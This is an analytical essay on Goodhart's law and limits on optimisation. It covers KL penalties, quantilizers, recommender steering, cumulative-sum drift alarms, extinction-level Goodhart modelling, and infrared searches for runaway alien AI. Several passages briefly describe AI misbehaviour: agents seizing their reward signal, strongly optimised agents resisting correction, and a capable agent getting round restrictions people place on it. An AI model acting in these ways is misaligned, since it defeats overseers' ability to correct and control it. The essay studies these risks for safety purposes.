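Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and that developers should not wait for signs of trouble before imposing one. Nobody can write down the true goal exactly, so nobody can measure how the proxy's errors are distributed or calculate where more optimisation starts to do harm. Developers could stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

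*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear at different points as optimisation gets stronger, starting with the regressional form and ending with the adversarial one. Tests of a weakly optimised system could therefore miss the worst problems.

Developers can sometimes find out how much optimisation is too much by going too far and then backing up. They can have people judge a model's answers during training and return to an earlier version when quality falls. That is good enough for a system that summarises articles, but not for one that could do irreversible damage. Maier, Maier and David are mainly concerned with such damage, because they expect strongly optimised agents to resist correction.

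Limiting optimisation need not mean losing much of its benefit. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, stopping at a quarter of the KL divergence at which true reward peaks still gives three quarters of the greatest possible gain. At four times the peak's divergence, the gain has disappeared. Developers who are unsure where the peak is would therefore do well to stop early. A limit would give up far more of the benefit on a task such as curing a disease, if only very unusual plans could succeed.

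*Take Goodhart Seriously* gives a good reason to limit optimisation but no figure for the limit, and choosing one is the harder problem. Without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can tell whether a safety margin is wide enough. A limit of 5 nats is cautious if decline starts at 10 nats but too high if it starts at 4. The same 5 nats can also represent different amounts of optimisation under different training methods. Restricting model size might backfire, since larger reward models are often better proxies. And even with a limit on training, a user can still run the trained model 1,000 times and keep the highest-scoring answer.

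### Which outcomes respond to limits

Limits should help prevent collapse caused by excessive ambition. A cap of 50 fish a year saves a full lake. An agent that quantilized over whole betting plans would rarely stake everything 20 times in a row, because people rarely do. Limits would do less for an agent that has lost track of its task. A cap of 10 units per meal would have prevented the 325-unit meals in *BioBlue* and reduced the damage, but the model could still have lost track of its task and eaten 10 units at every step.

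Limiting optimisation works well against homogenisation that comes from reward training. A KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. A quantilizer also preserves variety. If no plan has a probability above 1 in 10,000 in the base distribution, none can exceed 1% when q = 0.01, so the effective number of plans is at least 100. But this variety is between attempts, and any single plan could still fill a region with copies of one thing. Limits also can't restore variety that the base distribution lacks. Hintze and colleagues' loop between image models did not maximise a score, so a limit on optimisation would not have stopped it from converging on images such as lighthouses and cathedrals.

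For opacity, the choice of base matters most. If the base consists of human engineers' designs and 1 in 10,000 is unintelligible, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an unintelligible one at most 1% of the time. A base of random circuits like those Thompson started with would give no such protection, because they were tangled before the search began. Stopping early would probably have helped in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where solutions became largely unintelligible only late in training.

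### Small steps that add up

Gradual steering is the hardest outcome to limit, because a system can obey a limit at every step while its small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a human editor would show a reader an opinion piece on 10% of days. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may show one on 20% of days. Counting only the type of article, this diverges from the editor by 0.044 nats a day, within a daily limit of 0.05. Over a year of independent choices, the divergence adds up to 16 nats. No single opinion piece is unusual, but the reader sees 73 of them instead of about 36.

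The same thing can happen in training when developers periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the latest version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that k rounds with a penalty of strength β should give the same result as one round with strength β/k. In the earlier example of two answers with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, one round at β = 0.1 barely favours the better answer, but after a hundred rounds the model would give that answer almost every time. In the paper's experiments, proxy rewards roughly matched this prediction, but true reward was significantly higher with resets than without. Moving in small steps can therefore be better than one long run, even though it doesn't limit how far the model ends up from where it started.

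One remedy is to limit total change since a fixed date, but limiting change in the system's behaviour does not limit its effect on people. A recommender could show the same mixture of articles every day and still make its readers angrier each month. Limiting how far people may change would address this directly, but it would also block learning and could hold people to preferences they would have outgrown.

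Updating the proxy does not solve the problem either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that what people want stays the same while the AI changes the world. If the AI slowly changes what people want, they will choose each new proxy to fit their changed preferences, so the updates will follow the change instead of correcting it. Slowness is a safeguard in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but here it makes the change harder to notice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that a system can shift its own objective by changing its surroundings, but leaves this out of its main argument for simplicity.

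Limits on individual systems may also fail when many systems push in the same direction. If ten apps are each allowed to move a user's political opinions by 2 points on a 100-point scale, together they could move those opinions by 20 points without any app breaking its limit.

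## What evidence could tell the outcomes apart

Telling the four outcomes apart requires several measurements over the same period, because the outcomes show up in different places and some look alike at first.

### Five measurements

The table shows roughly what to expect from each outcome when it occurs alone. Cells marked (a) are where collapse and opacity look alike early on, and cells marked (b) are where homogenisation and gradual steering do.

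| Outcome | Consistency between repeated runs | Variety in the surroundings | People's ability to explain or predict results | Rate of change against a fixed baseline | Objective's score over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Usually low, but high in a stable degenerate state | Little change, unless the system does damage first | Falls as behaviour becomes erratic (a) | Often sudden | Falls, or sticks at its maximum after tampering |
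| Homogenisation | High if one pattern scores best, low if chance picks the winner | Falls (b) | High | Slow at first (b), then fast, then zero | Rises (b), then levels off |
| Opacity | High for performance, low for design | No typical change | Low, at least for explanation (a) | No typical rate | Rises and stays high |
| Gradual steering | High for direction, low for detail | Often falls slowly (b) | High for each step, low for the total | Slow and steady (b) | Rises slowly (b) |

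Rerunning a system from the same starting point shows whether it fails in the same way each time. An agent that has lost track of its task usually fails differently each time, so its error-incoherence is high, but an agent that has learned to seize its reward signal may do so in every run. Homogenisation produces the same pattern every time if that pattern scores best, but the pattern differs between runs if several score equally well and chance decides which one spreads. Two searches like Thompson's would probably produce circuits that work equally well but have little wiring in common. A recommender that steers people should push similar groups of users in the same direction, though perhaps with different articles.

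The effective number of types measures variety in the surroundings. Collapse doesn't change this number if the system only stops working, but it does if the system empties a lake first. Homogenisation lowers it by definition. Opacity has no typical effect, because a search could produce one strange design or thousands. Steering lowers variety if everyone moves towards the same tastes, but could raise it if two groups of users move towards different ones.

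Researchers can measure how well people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do in new cases and to explain why. Predictions about a collapsing system get worse as it becomes erratic. A uniform world, such as one full of paperclips, is very easy to predict. An opaque system can be predictable but unexplained, as Thompson's circuit was. With gradual steering, people can explain why an app recommended any one article but still not foresee where three years of recommendations will lead.

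The rate of change is less reliable evidence. Collapse is often sudden, but a fish stock can shrink for decades before the catch fails. If a pattern starts with a thousandth of the available material and doubles every year, it has only about 3% after five years but fills everything after about ten. Homogenisation can therefore look as slow as steering until late in the process. Opacity describes a result, which could be reached at any speed.

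The objective's score is the easiest of the five to record but the least useful on its own, because a rising score is compatible with all four outcomes, including the early stages of collapse. In a collapse, the score eventually falls, unless the system has taken over the signal and holds it at the maximum. In homogenisation, it rises until there is nothing left to convert. Opaque designs keep scoring well, since people would otherwise abandon them. Steering raises the score as people become more responsive.

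Collapse and opacity look alike early on because both can involve behaviour that nobody understands. For example, AlphaZero's queen move to c1 might have looked like a blunder. An independent test of performance soon distinguishes the two, because only the opaque system continues to succeed.

Homogenisation and steering are harder to tell apart because in both, the score can rise while variety slowly falls. One way to separate them is to observe people when they are not using the system. If a music app plays everyone the same ten songs but its users still choose varied music elsewhere, only the app's output has narrowed. If their choices elsewhere have narrowed too, the app may have changed their tastes.

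### Ruling out other causes

All of these signs can appear without optimisation. Models trained on the same text may use the same metaphor. An old payroll program can confuse everyone who reads it simply because it is large. Public opinion shifted long before recommender systems existed. An agent may start failing because a password has expired. Three kinds of test help distinguish these causes from optimisation.

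One test is to vary the strength of optimisation and see whether the effect changes with it. Suppose a company randomly divides its users into four groups and sets its recommender to strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 4. After a year, the groups' political opinions have moved by 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 points. Ordinary social change accounts for the 1.0 point of movement at strength 0, and each unit of strength adds 0.2. At strength 4, the recommender therefore caused 0.8 of the 1.8 points. If all four groups had moved by 1.8 points, the recommender would probably have caused none of the movement.

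Effects may not increase linearly with optimisation strength. Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, for example, had to be fairly accurate before the extra change in its readers appeared, so finding no effect at low strength does not rule one out in a much stronger system.

Another test is to run the process several times from different starting points and see whether the same type comes to dominate. If there are four equally common types and chance alone picks which one dominates, ten independent runs will all agree only about once in 262,000 attempts. Agreement across ten runs would therefore be strong evidence that something favours that type. Three runs would not be enough, because they would agree by chance one time in 16. The favoured type need not have the highest score, as in the imaginary loop that drifted towards cathedrals.

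Researchers therefore also need an unoptimised control. For uniform output, the control can be the same model before reward training. For steering, it can be users who receive random recommendations, and for collapse, a simple script that does the same task with the same tools. For opacity, researchers need human designs of the same size that do the same job. If engineers can explain only 30% of the human designs and the same share of the evolved ones, complexity alone could be the reason.

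Control groups in studies of steering are rarely unaffected, because people talk to each other. If a recommender moves its users by 2 points, and their conversations move the control group by half a point, the measured effect is only 1.5 points. If a system changed a whole society, there might be nobody left to serve as a control.

### Why slow change escapes notice

People tend to judge the present against the recent past. In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2018) describe how each new generation, without experience or records of earlier conditions in the natural world, accepts the conditions it grew up with as normal.

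People's standard of normal weather can also shift within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They measured how remarkable people found the temperature by counting posts about the weather in each county each week, and compared temperatures with those of the 1980s. In cold weeks, unusual cold prompted more posts, but it stopped doing so once a county had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row. People's idea of normal seemed to depend on the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

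People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but did not get used to them. After five to ten years, extreme temperatures still made their posts on other subjects more negative. If this also applies to changes caused by AI, a lack of complaints about a recommender would be poor evidence that it does no harm.

The results for heat are less precise than those for cold and depend on looking only at humid places. Twitter users are also not typical of the whole population, and people may remember a change without posting about it. But the moving baseline has a large effect when Moore and colleagues apply it to climate projections for a high-emissions scenario. Temperatures rise dramatically by the end of the century relative to a fixed baseline, but they are only slightly above what people would by then regard as normal, and 26% of years seem cooler than expected.

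The arithmetic is similar for any steady drift. Suppose a measure of readers' anger rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month, where one standard deviation is the size of its ordinary monthly ups and downs. After three years, it is 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 standard deviations above its starting level, which is easy to see. But the average of the previous 12 months reflects conditions 6.5 months earlier, so the measure is only about 6.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 standard deviations above that average, however long the drift continues. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs. If these follow a normal distribution, readers will seem calmer than they were over the previous year in about 27% of months.

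A fixed baseline solves this problem, and a method called cumulative-sum detection can find the drift long before it reaches 3.6. The method adds up small deviations that would mean little separately. Let xₜ be the measure's distance from the fixed baseline in month t, in standard deviations. Starting from S₀ = 0, calculate

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5),

and raise an alarm when S goes above 5. Subtracting 0.5 each month stops ordinary variation from building up, and S never drops below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the alarm.

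Without random variation, S stays at zero for the first five months of the drift, then rises to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 over the next four, and passes 5 in month 15. Anger that month is only 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline, a level that chance alone would reach in about one month in 15. With no drift, the method would give a false alarm about once in 78 years, provided each month's variation is normal and independent of the last. Measuring the gap from the previous 12 months instead of the fixed baseline would delay the alarm until month 42.

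The alarm shows that something has changed but not why. To allow for social change, we could apply the method to the difference in anger between the recommender's users and a control group. If the control group's anger rises by 0.06 a month, the difference grows by only 0.04. Assuming the difference has the same ordinary variation as before, the alarm then comes in month 28.

The format of a record also affects whether people notice a change. In experiments with climate data, people thought warming had more impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw average temperatures. The yes-or-no record made even gradual change look sudden, so it is better for drawing attention to a change than for judging its speed.

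### Could a model settle the extreme case?

Nobody could safely use these tests on the most extreme claim about unbounded optimisation, which is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what sort of mathematical model could help people decide.

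The claim is difficult to refute because it includes no threshold for how much optimisation is too much. Suppose one faulty goal becomes fatal at 10 units of optimisation power, another at 100, another at 1,000, and so on without end. Every one of these goals is fatal at some level, but at any given level some are not yet fatal. The claim is therefore consistent with a system that is harmless at today's strength, and even with one that would be harmless at any strength we could ever achieve.

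Kovarik and colleagues explain their approach with a rocket aimed at the Moon. A critic says that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle the argument, even if it is excellent in every other way. They examine a typical argument for extinction in the same way and derive conditions that a useful model has to meet:

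- Its designers must have at least tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of reality.
- The things people care about, such as happiness and harm, must not be basic elements of the model. If an agent can choose between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying what harm is.
- It must be possible to alter or dismantle almost anything in the model.
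- Some of its outcomes must represent human extinction.
- It must leave open the possibility that a capable agent gets round the restrictions people place on it, because the argument assumes that restrictions alone will not hold.

The simple models that make Goodhart's law easy to study don't meet these conditions. Well-being is one of four quantities in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, and a crash is one of four states in Cross and colleagues' railway junction, all specified in advance. These models can show how a faulty objective leads to a bad result, but not whether almost every objective would lead to extinction in a world like ours.

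Proving anything about the claim also requires a solvable model, meaning one for which a team of outstanding experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show rigorously that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker are solvable in this sense, but the real world and a perfect simulation of it are not. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues worry that any model that meets them all will be too complex to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the claim were true. Existing scientific methods might therefore be unable to establish whether the danger is real.

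If Kovarik and colleagues are right, we would expect to have no proof that AI will cause extinction, whether or not it will. The lack of a proof is therefore only weak evidence of safety, and it is not evidence of danger. They suggest that researchers might still learn something by splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. For example, researchers could use a model without people in it to study how often a faulty goal gives an agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings.

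### What an empty sky shows

If civilisations elsewhere have built unbounded optimisers, we might be able to see the results. A machine that turned a galaxy into paperclips or computers would need energy, most obviously from starlight, and almost all of it would end up as heat. Astronomers therefore look for galaxies that give off more infrared light than their stars and dust can explain. They usually imagine the machinery as a Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures around a star that collects its light.

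*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) used infrared measurements of 19,617 galaxies to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of the starlight of a galaxy like ours into heat at around room temperature. The limit is based on the chance of finding no such galaxy among N galaxies, which would be (1 − f)ᴺ if a fraction f of galaxies did this. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/N.

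They treated all the infrared light in the relevant bands as possible waste heat. This gives a cautious upper limit on waste heat, but it cannot identify a galaxy that actually contains machinery. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled each galaxy's stars, dust, central black hole and possible waste heat together. It found no waste heat from technology. With 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies like these have swarms that intercept a quarter of their starlight.

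Astronomers also face confounds, because warm dust around a black hole can look very much like waste heat. Curtis and colleagues found that a model that omits waste heat wrongly attributes it to a black hole or to newborn stars. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) notes that, within our own galaxy, dust around young stars and debris from colliding bodies can make an ordinary star look like a Dyson sphere.

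To check their method, Curtis and colleagues added known amounts of artificial waste heat to the data. In old, quiet galaxies they could detect swarms that intercepted as little as 4–5% of the starlight, but in dusty galaxies where stars were still forming, a swarm had to intercept 20% or more to be detected. People who monitor AI systems could likewise add a known drift to their data and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

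The Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that a planet like Earth will produce a civilisation visible from afar. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that runaway AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would itself be visible. If many civilisations had reached our stage and most had built such an AI, we should see some of these AIs, or they should already have reached us. The absence of visibly remade galaxies is therefore evidence against a universe with both many civilisations and expanding maximisers, but it does not show that an AI built on Earth would be safe.

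The simplest alternative is that there are very few civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with nine unknown factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. An empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with the same average of 0.1, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%. The silence is then not very surprising and is weak evidence about how civilisations end.

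Maximisers might also collapse before they spread. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that AIs with contradictory or unstable goals might become powerful enough to destroy themselves and their makers before leaving home. A commenter replied that collapse would have to be extremely reliable, because a single AI could fill the galaxy if it launched self-copying probes before it broke down. If there had been 100,000 such AIs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching lasting probes, the chance that none did would be practically zero. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about 90%.

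Fast expansion would also be hard to see, because the AI would arrive soon after the first light from it. If an AI a billion light years away spread towards us at half the speed of light, we could watch it approach for a billion years. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about 10 million years. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that if such expanders exist, they probably move very fast, since otherwise we would expect to see large regions under their control. One objection is that if fast expanders were common, most civilisations with an empty sky would have arisen earlier in the universe's history than ours.

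These searches would miss an AI that used little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar panels near Earth's orbit could collect in a few hours. Machines could spread through the neighbouring stars this way without visibly changing their light. Such expansion fits a cautious explorer better than an unbounded maximiser, which would have a use for all the starlight it could collect.

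Even a perfect survey might not reveal how likely civilisations like ours are to expand. A thousand civilisations, each with a 0.1% chance of expanding, would produce one expander on average, and so would a single civilisation that was certain to expand. Olson and Ord's model in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) gives the same estimated chance of expansion after a search that finds no expanding civilisations as before it. Their result assumes that we know almost nothing about how common civilisations are, and it uses a disputed rule that favours hypotheses with more observers in our position. They also group together every reason for not expanding, from extinction to a deliberate choice.

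The lack of any sign of alien civilisations in the sky is some evidence against widespread, visible homogenisation, but little evidence for or against the other outcomes. An AI that had collapsed early, or had slowly steered its makers into a comfortable decline, would leave nothing that a telescope in another galaxy could detect.

### When one outcome leads to another

Outcomes could also follow one another. Homogenisation led to collapse in Huang, Xu and Li's training runs, if they are right about the cause. An agent that seized its reward signal might reverse that order. It would first abandon its task, which is a kind of collapse, and might then cover the surrounding land with identical power stations to protect the signal.

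The right response depends on whether the loss of variety or the failure came first. If a loss of variety made a system fail, restoring variety should help. If the system failed first and then repeated itself because it could not produce anything better, adding variety would treat only a symptom.

Alarms can go off in the wrong order, because cumulative-sum detection finds a large change sooner than a small one. Suppose users' tastes start to drift in month 1 by 0.1 standard deviations a month, and the system's errors jump by 2 standard deviations in month 10. The alarm for errors comes in month 13 and the alarm for tastes in month 15, although tastes began to change first. A better estimate of when each change began is the last month in which its running total was zero. This is month 5 for tastes and month 9 for errors, which gives the right order.

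An earlier change did not necessarily cause a later one, since a third change, such as a new version of the model, could have caused both. The best way to find out is to block the earlier change and see whether the later one still occurs. Huang, Xu and Li did this by keeping several strategies in use during training, and the drop in accuracy did not appear. For a system that has already changed millions of people, the closest substitute may be to block the change in a few randomly chosen regions.

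Opacity makes the outcomes harder to tell apart, because people who do not understand a system may not know which changes to measure. They can still keep dated copies of the model, samples of its output and regular surveys of its users, and decide later what to look for. If nobody recorded how varied the output was before the system began to fail, no later test can show whether the loss of variety or the failure came first.
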